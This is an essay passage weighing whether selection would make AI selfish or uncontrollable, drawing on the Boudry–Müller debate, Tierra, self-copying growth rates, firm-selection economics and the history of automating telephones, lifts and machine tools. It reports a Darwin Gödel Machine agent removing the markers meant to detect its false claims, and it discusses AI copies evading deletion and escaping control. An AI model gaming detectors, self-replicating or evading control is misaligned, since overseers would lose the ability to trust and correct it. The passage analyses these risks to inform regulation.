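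Boudry continues the argument in *What Does AI Want?* by distinguishing the drives of animals, which persist across situations and serve survival, from the "goals" of software, which are narrow and depend on context. A language model does nothing unless someone prompts it. He quotes Drexler's observation that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, not on whole systems that face threats to their survival. He also cites Drexler's point that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for a task and then stop, with no lasting entity among them.

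That describes a chatbot better than an agent that works through a long assignment on one instruction. Such an agent doesn't sit and wait, and it may treat an interruption as an obstacle while the assignment lasts. But this temporary goal is still far from an animal's drive to survive, and Boudry argues persuasively that nobody has shown how selection among products would turn such a goal into a survival drive.

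### Judging by visible behaviour

In their July *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complicated AI by its "phenotype", the behaviour they can observe. Tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Müller and his colleagues add that usefulness and controllability conflict, which makes the risk worse.

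Simple statistics support them on rare failures. If a system passes n tests without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, since a system with that rate would pass all n tests 5% of the time. A clean record over 10,000 tests is compatible with three failures in every 10,000 uses. For a system that people use a million times a day, that would be 300 serious failures daily. Doubling the number of clean tests only halves that figure, and more testing helps only if the tests resemble the situations in which the failures occur.

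Boudry accepts that testers will see only the surface and that this carries some risk. He answers that for thousands of years breeders chose dogs by looks and behaviour, knowing nothing about genetics, and the dogs turned out well. Darwin described the same limitation in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote. He wrote that people can act only on "external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ.

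The comparison fails if selection changes the link between what people see and what they care about. A breeder who rejected every dog that growled might get gentle dogs or dogs that bite without growling. Something like the second outcome happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one agent scored well by removing the markers its makers used to detect false claims.

Anyone who looked only at the score would have seen an improvement. So even when people breed deliberately, they can get a trait they don't want if the measure they use doesn't detect it.

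The episode also bears on Boudry's claim that language models produce only the appearance of deception, just as they can produce the appearance of being in love. He reserves the word "deception" for false signals that help the deceiver survive or reproduce, such as a moth's misleading wing pattern, and argues that a language model has no such stake. He may be right about language models in general. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, agents that scored well were more likely to have descendants, so an agent that fooled the detector improved its chances of reproducing. This feedback loop between concealment and persistence requires neither an intention to deceive nor any earlier selfishness. But it ran inside a closed experiment, with no competition between products.

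The model of controllability can allow for imperfect tests. If test results have a correlation of q with real controllability, then choosing systems that test well changes the real trait by only k × q, and the formula becomes

change in average controllability = (b × r + k × q) / w̄

With r at −0.3 and q at 0.5, selectors must now give the test results more than 60% as much weight as usefulness, double what they needed when they could see the trait itself. If q falls to zero, no amount of weight on the test helps. Rejecting systems that fail a test can itself lower q if the survivors are better at passing the test but no better behaved. Boudry cites a finding that successive models score increasingly well on tests of alignment, and he calls this domestication working as advertised. The rising scores are good news to the extent that q has stayed high, but we can't tell from the scores alone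 whether it has.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm that caution can do. He cites governments that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots. He accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes, and he supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents. The two sides disagree about the evidence and the principle, but they hardly disagree about this ban, which is the measure that matters most to both.

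### What evolves when programs copy themselves

The best-known example of digital evolution without a breeder is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote around 1990. It simulates a computer running short programs that do nothing except copy themselves. Ray started with one 80-instruction program. Its descendants competed for memory and processing time, and random changes altered some of their instructions. Whenever memory filled up, the system deleted programs, starting mainly with the oldest, without anyone scoring them or picking out the good ones.

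Parasites soon appeared. One had only 45 instructions, because it had lost its copying instructions and ran a neighbour's instead. Some hosts became resistant. Others became hyper-parasites, which took over the processing time of any parasite that tried to run their instructions and used it to copy themselves. Boudry, who takes the case from Müller's group, lists deception and arms races among the results.

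These programs were much simpler than those in a pocket calculator, and they had no goals. They were thoroughly selfish, but only in the evolutionary sense, which required no earlier selfish motive. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research makes the same point with rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the behaviour of mammals. When copying escapes human choice, it can therefore cause harm without intelligence.

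However, Tierra depended on a good deal of design. Random changes usually break ordinary software, but Ray gave his programs an unusually forgiving language, in which a randomly changed program often still ran. This obstacle is lower for AI agents, because a language model can propose changes that make sense.

Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, but say that evolution did not produce this ability. Such copying falls short of the evolution seen in Tierra. For natural selection to take over, the copies would have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit, find computers to run on, and keep multiplying for many generations while people tried to delete them.

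Whether the last requirement is met depends on R, the average number of further copies that each copy makes before someone deletes it. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infections. A population grows only if R is greater than 1. Suppose that every copy would make three more if left alone, but people delete 70% of copies before they make any. R is then 0.3 × 3, or 0.9, and the population shrinks. If people delete only 60% of the copies of some variant in time, its R is 1.2 and it grows. Starting from 1,000 ordinary copies and one copy of the variant, after 30 generations there would be, on average, about 42 ordinary copies and 240 copies of the variant.

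This is what Müller's group mean when they warn that imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Stricter control is still worth having. With 70% deletion, the original 1,000 copies produce about 9,000 more before they die out, each of which could be an evasive variant. With 95% deletion, R is 0.15 and they produce fewer than 180. To spread, a variant would then have to cut its risk of deletion from 95% to under 67% in one step. The institute recommends "absolute and complete" human control over reproduction. That is the ideal, but slightly weaker control could still stop most outbreaks before anything evolved.

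### Whether bred traits would last

A reader commenting on Boudry's essay argued that AI could become feral but never wild, because any AI that went feral would start with the traits people had bred into it. The reader compared wolves, which have never been under human control, with stray dogs, which descend from animals that people bred. Even after generations of choosing their own mates, feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick a person than to bite.

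The evidence from dogs is encouraging, but it is not a severe test. Strays mostly live near people and eat what people throw away, so friendliness may still help them survive. Bred docility would be less secure in a population that gained nothing from it. How long it lasted would depend on how much it slowed reproduction and how faithfully the copies inherited it. Suppose one copy in a million lacks the trait, and its descendants lack it too. If such copies multiply 1.5 times as fast as docile ones, they will be in the majority after about 34 generations. If their advantage is only 1%, it will take about 1,400. For animals, even 34 generations would take decades, but a program that copied itself every hour would get through them in a day and a half. With perfect copying, no copy would ever lose the trait, so the AI would stay as docile as it was when it escaped.

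Boudry makes a similar point about time. When Müller's group asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", he answered that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had spent an immense period in the wild being selected for spreading between hosts, while AI has been domesticated for its whole history. Müller and colleagues say that he misread them, and that they meant only that people knew the routes to a pandemic beforehand and could have regulated them better. Even if he did, his point is still a reason to expect the first feral AI to be poorly adapted to feral life. It is less reassuring about later ones if generations are short, because they could adapt quickly.

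Boudry expects feral AI to lead to a long arms race without a final winner, as computer viruses have. Defenders have always caught up with a new virus before it reached every computer, and he thinks well-behaved AI will help to hunt down the rest. He also notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, but that is largely because they need them. Feral AI would need people only as long as people ran the power stations and repaired the computers. Boudry mentions that competitors can be an exception, as when early humans drove several large animals to extinction, though he adds that feral AI would face domesticated AI and not just slow-witted prey.

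An AI that escaped human control might not undergo blind selection. Boudry and Friederich suggest that a sufficiently intelligent system would plan its own successors, as breeders do, rather than rely on trial and error. They see this as continuing a long trend in which intelligence has taken over from natural selection, first on farms and then in culture. If they are right, the evolutionary argument for selfishness would be weaker in the case where AI would be most dangerous. The system would choose its successors' traits according to its own preferences, and the evolutionary argument gives no information about those.

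### Where domestication ends

All of this assumes that people can tell when a population has gone feral, but biologists find that boundary hard to draw even for animals. Boudry and Friederich note that house cats are only partly domesticated by the usual test of who controls reproduction, since most cats choose their own mates. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from a wider range of relationships than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others.

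AI agents could multiply as many house cats do, with people setting limits but not choosing which ones reproduce. A company might let an agent start extra copies of itself when work piles up and stop them when the work is done. People would set a monthly budget and could end the arrangement, but nobody would approve each copy. If the copies also keep notes that later copies inherit, and the agent starts more of whichever kind has done best, the company is running a small evolving population inside a system that most people would say it controls.

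Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to look for exactly such loops. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague to enforce, and propose that an assessment should cover five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist from one version to the next;
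- whether anything produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification;
- what selects among the variants, which could be a benchmark, sales, users' attention or success at evading controls;
- what the system can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's procedures.

The first four restate Lewontin's conditions and the need for reproduction in terms an auditor could check. Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to keep records of descent that cover system prompts, memories and merged models as well as weights. Such records would fill a gap in the family trees of AI models, which show little about how behaviour passes from one deployment to the next. Their proposed conditions for release include that agents may not obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, that developers can revoke each variant,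 and that every system passes shutdown tests in unfamiliar circumstances.

Most of these are prohibitions, and few involve measurement, although Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds. An estimate of R would be a natural addition, because it would distinguish an agent whose copies die out when a budget ends from one whose copies could sustain themselves. The shutdown tests share the weakness of all tests of visible behaviour. The rules on copying are more robust because they don't depend on knowing what a system is like inside.

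## How strongly markets select among technologies

A company that forbids its agents to copy themselves, or pays people to check their work, gives up some speed and revenue. The selection argument requires markets to remove such a company, or shrink it until its caution makes no difference. Economists have disputed since 1950 how reliably markets do this to firms that perform worse than they could, and for about 30 years they have had records of individual firms with which to measure it.

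### Survival in place of rational choice

The idea began as a response to a problem in economic theory, which assumed that firms maximise profit although managers rarely know enough to do so. Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that economists could drop this assumption and keep most of their predictions, because firms that make a profit survive whether their managers reasoned well or were lucky, while those that make losses disappear. Suppose wages rise and no firm changes its methods. Firms that already use little labour per machine will have lower costs than the rest, so more of them will survive and the average firm will use less labour per machine.

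Milton Friedman went further than Alchian in 1953, writing that natural selection among firms helps to validate the assumption that they maximise profit. Alchian thought that a firm needs only a profit to survive, and can earn one by doing better than its actual competitors. In a race the fastest runner wins, he wrote, "even if all the competitors loaf". Likewise, if every AI company kept a person in charge, none would lose customers to a bolder rival. The pressure starts when one company abandons that restraint, and its strength depends on how much that company gains.

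Alchian also warned against treating survival as proof of merit. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the loser of the first toss draws level. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm's long survival is therefore poor evidence of good management unless we know how many firms started.

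Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that Friedman's argument had several gaps. A firm that does the right thing by chance this year may do something else next year, so selection can build only on behaviour that persists. Selection also requires profitable firms to expand, and a family business whose owners spend the profits on houses stays the same size, however well it is run. And new firms keep entering the market with untested habits, so selection is never complete.

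*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys other difficulties that later theorists raised. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that the policy with the highest expected profit is not the policy most likely to survive. A firm that maximises the expected value of its owners' dividends keeps only limited reserves, and a run of losses eventually exhausts them. By this reasoning, a cautious AI company with large reserves might outlast a bolder one that earns more in an average year. Blume and Easley found in 2002 that inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones, because prices change as firms grow, and the ranking of firms by profit changes with prices.

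Investors can also keep a firm going through years of losses, in which case the market has to select among investors before it can select among firms. In models where people can trade on every possible event, those with accurate beliefs end up with the money, provided they are as patient as the others. This can fail when people can't trade on some events. Optimists bid up the price of an asset, well-informed investors respond by saving less, and the optimists' share of wealth grows. In this way, enthusiastic investors could keep an unprofitable kind of AI in business for a long time.

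### Routines, search and selection

Winter's objections led to a theory that supplied the missing parts. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, made the routine their counterpart to the gene. A routine is a firm's settled way of doing something, such as scheduling production or setting prices. Much of it consists of know-how that nobody has written down, so it persists from year to year and rivals can copy it only imperfectly. A typical simulation in this style repeats five steps:

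1. Each firm produces as much as its routine and its stock of machinery allow.
2. The firms' total output sets the market price, and the price determines each firm's profit.
3. Firms with disappointing profits search for a better routine, either by trying something new or by imitating a competitor.
4. A searching firm adopts what it finds if it expects to do better with it, and otherwise carries on as before.
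5. Profitable firms invest and expand, while loss-making firms contract.

Search corresponds to mutation, but it is far from blind. As Nelson later stressed, both innovation and selection in an economy are largely purposeful and often draw on strong knowledge.

The strength of selection depends on how much of their profits firms reinvest. Suppose two firms of equal size earn returns of 10% and 4% a year on their capital. If both reinvest everything, the more profitable firm will own 64% of their combined capital after ten years. If both pay out half their profits, it will own 57%. Competition can therefore be intense enough to keep managers constantly worried about their rivals and still change the make-up of an industry slowly.

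### Splitting an industry's productivity growth

An industry can become more productive because its firms improve or because the better firms take business from the worse ones. Economists separate the two with a formula:

change in average productivity = Σ s̄ᵢ Δπᵢ + Σ Δsᵢ π̄ᵢ

- πᵢ is the productivity of firm i, usually output per worker, and Δπᵢ is its change from one year to the next.
- sᵢ is the firm's share of the industry, and Δsᵢ is the change in that share.
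- A bar marks the average of the two years.

The first sum captures improvement within firms. The second captures reallocation between them, and it is positive when more productive firms gain share. An invented industry of two firms shows how the formula works:

| | Share, year 1 | Share, year 2 | Productivity, year 1 | Productivity, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50% | 55% | 100 | 102 |
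| Firm B | 50% | 45% | 80 | 84 |

Average productivity rises from 90 to 93.9. Improvement within firms contributes 2.95 of this and reallocation 0.95, or about a quarter. The Price equation splits the rise in nearly the same way, with reallocation as the selection part and improvement within firms as the redesign part. It weights each firm's improvement by that firm's share in the second year, so it would give 2.9 for improvement within firms and 1.0 for reallocation.

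Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, applied the formula to 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in four countries, mostly from 2000 to 2007. They then estimated how much of the variation in firms' sales growth productivity accounted for.

| | Firms | Reallocation's share of productivity growth | Variation in sales growth that productivity accounts for |
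|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 3,049 | 9% | 15% |

The percentages are for the median industry in each country. The negative figure for Germany means that workers moved, on balance, to slightly less productive firms. Dosi and colleagues expected stronger selection in Britain and America because their markets are freer, but did not find it. Particular industries did not stand out consistently across countries either. In textiles, reallocation accounted for 57% of productivity growth in France and was negative in every other country studied.

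These figures leave out selection through firms opening and closing, because the data did not reliably show when this happened. About half of new firms close within five years, but studies disagree about how much this turnover adds to an industry's productivity.

A more serious limitation is that the formula tracks firms, and a technology can spread without any firm gaining on another. When rivals copy a useful feature, as in the earlier example of ten firms, nearly all of its spread counts as change within firms. Alchian expected much of this copying, since managers who don't know what will work imitate whoever is doing well. So selection among firms can be weak while selection among the tools they use is rapid. Weak selection among firms is, however, evidence against the claim that a firm must adopt the new tool or fail.

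### Does efficiency make firms grow?

Dosi and colleagues found that, in the median industry, a firm's sales growth rose by about 0.2 percentage points for each 1% of extra productivity in the current year, and fell by about the same amount for each 1% of extra productivity in the year before. A firm that became 10% more productive and stayed that way would therefore see a one-time sales gain of about 2%, but almost no further growth from staying ahead of its rivals.

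The earlier calculations about agents and tools assumed an advantage that compounds in every generation. If agents instead raise a firm's sales only once, a firm without them falls behind by that amount and then grows at the same rate. Suppose caution made a firm 20% less productive. On these estimates, its sales would end up about 4% lower, and few firms would fail because of that. Firms evidently survive much larger productivity gaps. In a typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it, and both were in business. However, selection was stronger among small and medium-sized firms, so caution is riskier for a start-up than for a large firm.

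An earlier study by an overlapping team suggests that the weak link is between profit and growth. *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, tracks Italian firms from 1991 to 2004 and French firms from 1989 to 2004, industry by industry. More efficient firms were persistently more profitable, as theory predicts. But neither efficiency nor profit did much to predict growth, and differences in productivity accounted for only 3% to 5% of the variation in growth. In terms of Nelson and Winter's model, firms with good routines earn profits but don't reliably use them to expand. Winter had pointed to this link between profit and expansion in 1964.

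Such results may rest on a poor measure of efficiency, because most records give a firm's revenue per worker rather than its output per worker. Suppose one concrete plant delivers 110 loads per worker at $95 a load, and another delivers 100 loads per worker at $105. The first is 10% more efficient, but the second has slightly higher revenue per worker.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), measured efficiency without relying on revenue by studying American plants whose output can be counted, such as makers of concrete, coffee and ice. They found that efficient plants tend to charge lower prices, so measures based on revenue miss part of their advantage. Efficiency and strong demand both helped plants survive, though demand mattered more, and earlier work had understated both effects. Markets in these industries selected for profitability,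 which depended partly on efficiency and partly on other things, such as a good location and loyal customers.

So selection is probably somewhat stronger than it appears from revenue figures, but it favors a mixture of traits, which helps both a cautious AI company whose customers trust it and a careless one with a famous name.

Recent studies disagree about the long run. Kondziella (2026), in *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion*, found that Swedish firms grew more unequal in size between 1997 and 2017, mainly because size differences widened among older firms of the same age. The paper's model reproduces that pattern when lasting differences in productivity widen, but not when expansion becomes cheaper or barriers to new firms rise. In the model, more productive firms also take business from less productive ones, which raises overall productivity.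 Amundsen and Poschke also start from the observation that the top firms are far more productive than the rest and account for a large share of economic activity. An advantage too small to detect in a year's noisy sales figures may still matter over 20 years. But Kondziella infers the role of productivity by fitting a model to firm sizes, which is less direct evidence than observing efficient firms grow.

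Other studies find that the most productive firms are not always the fastest growing or the largest. *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) reports that firms' assets grow faster as output per worker rises, but only up to a point, beyond which they grow more slowly. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* reports that productivity increases with revenue up to about the 90th percentile of firms, then falls sharply among the largest. The largest firms stand out for their scalability, meaning that when they increase all their inputs by the same proportion, their output rises by a larger percentage than it would at other firms. Differences in scalability account for roughly two-thirds of the variation in firm size within industries.

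That finding may be the most favourable to the selection argument. A firm that relies on human approval must hire and train more people as it grows, while a firm that relies on agents can mostly buy more computing. If markets reward scalability more than efficiency, they could favour autonomy even where agents do each task no better than people. Real agents may not scale so easily, though, because the work of supervising them and repairing their mistakes also grows.

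All these estimates come from ordinary firms with ordinary differences between them, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if agents made one firm ten times as productive as another, a larger gap than economists have usually observed. They are still evidence against the assumption, common in writing about AI races, that any competitive disadvantage is soon fatal.

### When the worse technology wins

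Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. A telephone is useless to its only owner, and developers write more programs for a popular computer than for a rare one. In 1989 Brian Arthur showed that when such technologies compete, the worse one can win even if every buyer chooses sensibly.

In one model, two equally common kinds of buyer arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Each buyer picks whichever is worth more to them at that moment.

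| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| First kind of buyer | 10 | 8 |
| Second kind of buyer | 8 | 14 |
| Added for each earlier buyer of the same technology | 1 | 1 |

B is the better choice for society, with an average value of 11 against 9 before counting earlier buyers. At first each buyer picks the technology they prefer, so the lead wanders like a running count of coin tosses. But if A ever gets seven buyers ahead, even people who prefer B will choose A, because 8 + 7 is more than 14. If B gets three ahead, people who prefer A will choose B. From then on, everyone buys the leader and its lead grows. The chance that A gets seven ahead before B gets three ahead is 3/10, so the worse technology takes the whole market 30% of the time. Economists call this outcome lock-in, and they call a process path-dependent if its result depends on such early accidents.

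The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that this layout, which dates from the 1870s and helped keep the type bars of early machines from jamming, survived long after jamming had stopped being a problem. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on Dvorak's layout gained enough speed to repay the cost of the training within ten days of full-time work.

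Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor. Dvorak served in the Navy during the war and probably had a hand in its experiments. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists retrained on Dvorak's layout needed over 25 days to regain their old speed, and then improved less with further practice than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. In later ergonomic studies, Dvorak's layout had an advantage of only a few per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis added that Arthur's model leaves out people with a reason to prevent the bad outcome. An owner of technology B, for instance, can sell it cheaply to the first few buyers and recover the loss later.

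"The Fable of the Keys" makes the stronger case about keyboards. A difference of a few per cent in typing speed is hardly a market failure, and may not justify retraining. But the paper doesn't refute Arthur's mathematics, and an owner who subsidises early buyers may be promoting the worse technology. Lock-in remains possible where users gain a lot from one another and switching is costly. Researchers still disagree about how often it has left the world with a much worse technology.

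Lock-in could either favor or hinder agentic AI. If websites, banks and government offices adapted their systems to agents, each new agent would become more useful and firms without agents would fall behind, whether or not agents were initially the better product. But if early standards required a person's signature at certain steps, software makers would design their products to include it, and an agent that skipped it would be usable in fewer places. Path dependence makes early choices unusually important, so it does not support the claim that competition leads to the same result whatever people decide at the start.

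### How car models disappeared

Data on car models provide evidence about products, which most studies of firms do not. Erik Gjesfjeld and colleagues (2016) recorded the first and last year of production of about 3,500 car and truck models made in America between 1896 and 2014. They estimated how quickly models appeared and disappeared, using a method that palaeontologists apply to fossil species. Both rates fell about fourfold over the history of the industry. In the last 30 years of the period, more models disappeared than appeared.

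The team compared possible causes and found that competition explained the changing rates better than oil prices or the size of the economy. Competition here meant crowding. When many models were already on sale, manufacturers introduced fewer new ones or withdrew more of the old. This supports the idea that products compete for limited room, but it doesn't show which features helped a model last or whether better cars replaced worse ones. Manufacturers also choose when to end a model, sometimes to replace it with a similar car under a new name. Still, the fall in both rates fits an industry in which early experiment gave way to a few established designs and a smaller number of large firms. Any room for choosing among very different designs would have been greatest near the beginning.

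### Why flying and nuclear power became safer

Even strong selection is harmful only if the market rewards something harmful. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power, both dangerous technologies, became safer over decades in which companies and countries competed to develop them, and they note that Hendrycks accepts that this can happen. Flying is now far safer, and nuclear power causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents. The calculated frequency of reactor core damage has also fallen as designs have improved.

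They credit engineers' better understanding of the relevant physics, standards set by national and international regulators, and the customers and lawsuits that airlines lost when they neglected safety. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures came to light and led to expensive settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy.

Boudry and Friederich also describe safety as what passengers have wanted most from airlines. This is doubtful as an account of how people buy tickets, since most travellers compare prices and departure times. They can leave safety out of the comparison because regulators ground aircraft that fall below standards no passenger could check. In a 1990 study of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986, Nancy Rose found that less profitable carriers tended to have more accidents, particularly among smaller airlines. So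 financial pressure may well have worked against safety, while regulation and better engineering more than made up for it.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator fails to catch a dangerous design. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software relying on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. A US House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes blamed them partly on Boeing's haste to compete with a new Airbus and on a regulator that had delegated too much of its work to Boeing. The market punished the error only after the crashes, which cost Boeing billions of dollars.

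Nuclear power is a weaker test of competition, because state companies or monopolies with regulated prices built many of the world's reactors. A better test came when about half of America's commercial reactors passed from such utilities to independent producers that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Catherine Hausman (2014) compared reactors before and after the sales with reactors that were not sold, and found that safety improved. A likely reason is that owners earn nothing from a reactor while it is shut down for repairs, so they profit from keeping it reliable. However, the same federal regulator supervised the plants throughout, and the owners competed only within its rules.

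After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators also set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, because a meltdown at one could turn the public against them all. AI companies might come to see a disaster at a competitor in the same way. But Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think that nuclear regulation became excessive and seriously slowed the technology's growth. If AI followed that pattern, the rules would make it safer partly by making it less common, and a country without the rules would have a reason not to adopt them.

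AI differs from both technologies in ways that Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. Engineers can list the main ways in which a reactor might lose its coolant and design against each, but no comparable list exists for a system used for everything from tutoring to biology. Engineers also understand how a reactor works, whereas a large neural network often surprises its makers. Boudry and Friederich reply that these differences make AI harder to regulate without making it selfish. Because AI is widely used, many people will test it against many different requirements, none of which rewards a drive to dominate.

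This seems right for deliberate requirements. Opacity still matters for selection, because buyers can reject only what they detect, and opacity makes what testers observe a less reliable guide to how a system behaves.

Airliners and the price-fixing AI described earlier also differ in whom they harm. An unsafe airliner kills the airline's own customers in public, and investigators can usually establish why. The price-fixing AI harms outsiders, who may never learn that anything happened. Competition rewards such a system unless the law makes its owner or maker pay for the harm, and a court can do that only if somebody can trace the harm to the system.

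## Whether past competition favoured machines that work without people

Airliners can fly most of a route by themselves, but airlines still put two pilots in each one. Other civilian machines could work without an operator long before their owners used them that way. Their histories are a more direct test of the prediction about autonomy than figures on firm growth.

### Telephone switching

Early telephone callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could do this job in 1889, and an exchange in La Porte, Indiana, began using his system in 1892. AT&T, which ran most American telephones, introduced its first dial telephones only in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last local exchange to change over, in 1978, was on a Californian island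 with about 2,000 residents.

AT&T had plenty of capital and made its own equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute much of the delay in automating its exchanges to how many other activities depended on operators. Operators timed calls for billing and helped confused callers. Callers asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do with a dial until it had letters beside the numbers. Dial service also required new handsets, directories and wiring, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

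Their model shows how a firm can lose money by installing a machine that does its own job more cheaply. Each activity in the firm combines a task of its own with a shared task, in this case switching, and costs

g = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − βM

- γ₀ is 1 if a machine does the switching and 0 if a person does.
- γᵢ is the same for the activity's own task.
- α is the saving from using machines for both tasks, half of it from each.
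- M is 1 if both tasks use the same method and 0 if they don't, and β is the saving when they match.

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. An activity costs 0.85 if people do everything, 0.90 if a machine takes over only the switching, and 0.65 if machines do both tasks. Automating the switching alone lowers the cost only if α/2 is greater than β. A firm in this position may keep its operators for years and then replace them quickly once it can afford to change everything else too.

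City size also mattered. An exchange with 45,000 subscribers has over a billion possible connections, so switchboards became unmanageable in large cities first. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied had at least some dial service, but only 7% of those ranked below 500th did.

Competition did not clearly favour automatic switching. After its patents expired in 1894, Bell, AT&T's system, faced thousands of independent companies, which had about half the market by 1907. Price (2019) recounts in *Goodbye, Operator* that the independents adopted automatic switching first, while Bell's managers thought operators gave better service. Bell won anyway, largely because it controlled the long-distance lines and denied them to other companies' customers. Automatic switching didn't save its early adopters from a competitor with a different advantage, but Bell's win doesn't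 show that operators were better than machines, since most independents used operators too.

From 1913 AT&T was in effect a regulated monopoly, so it faced little competitive pressure to automate quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state monopolies ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison can't show how fast competing companies would have automated. The case is therefore weak evidence about competition, although it is good evidence that interdependence causes delay.

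### Passenger lifts

In 1891 Andrew Coyle of Washington applied for a patent on a lift with a button for each floor, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Private houses and small apartment buildings soon had lifts that passengers worked themselves. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) reported that people in 1900 stepped into a driverless lift, saw no operator and walked straight out.

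Fear was only part of the reason operators kept their jobs for another half-century. Early automatic lifts had to move slowly to stop level with the floor, and they answered one call at a time. Engineers at the manufacturer Otis largely solved both problems in the 1920s. Lee Gray, the historian who wrote the Elevator World series, cites a 1927 estimate that a building with two lifts running day and night could save about $4,000 a year in operators' wages. But passengers still had to open and close the doors, and these lifts went mostly into buildings with little traffic. Some busier buildings used operators at rush hour and push buttons when traffic was light.

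A strike by New York's operators in 1945 brought the city to a halt and gave landlords a new reason to want automatic lifts. Manufacturers had also improved the lifts. Otis advertised an electronic system that it said made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time, and Time's *Goods & Services* put the extra cost of installation at only 2.5%. But landlords compete for tenants, who were nervous about riding without an operator. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 report that owners of new buildings were paying operators to ride in automatic lifts until tenants felt confident enough to press the buttons. In the meantime, recorded voices told passengers what to do.

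Landlords also had to deal with unions and officials. In *Katz 737 Corp. v. Weaver*, a New York court upheld an order requiring a landlord who removed the lift operators to keep an extra attendant in the lobby. But once the change began in earnest, it was quick. Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) quotes a union president as saying that the number of operators in New York had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000.

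### Machine tools and the control of work

A numerically controlled machine tool cuts metal by following coded instructions, whereas older tools needed a machinist to work the wheels and levers. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first one in the early 1950s for the US Air Force, which wanted helicopter parts more precise than skilled machinists could readily make.

*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) describes how computerised machine tools spread. The early machines were very expensive, and most buyers were aircraft makers with "cost-plus" contracts, under which the government paid their costs and added a profit. These firms had little need to cut costs, so price competition can't explain the first purchases. Other industries began buying in large numbers in the 1970s, after Japanese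 manufacturers designed cheaper, less precise machines and microprocessors replaced special-purpose circuits. By 1990 computerised tools made up an estimated 40% of the value of machine tools in the industries that used them most, and about 25% in car making.

In his 1984 book *Forces of Production*, the historian David Noble argued that numerical control beat a rival method, record-playback, for reasons other than efficiency. In record-playback, a machinist made a part by hand while the machine recorded the movements and then repeated them. Noble thought this method was equally promising but lost because the Air Force paid for numerical control and because managers disliked leaving skilled workers in control of production. Numerical control let a programmer in an office write the instructions.

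Reviewers disagreed about the book. According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in Technology and Culture, the labour historian David Brody called its approach dogmatic, and Merritt Roe Smith admired the book but complained that it neglected economic explanations. B. Kuttner, the president of a toolmaking company, gave an economic explanation in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that small workshops had adopted numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that he had never seen the change succeed without an experienced machinist in charge.

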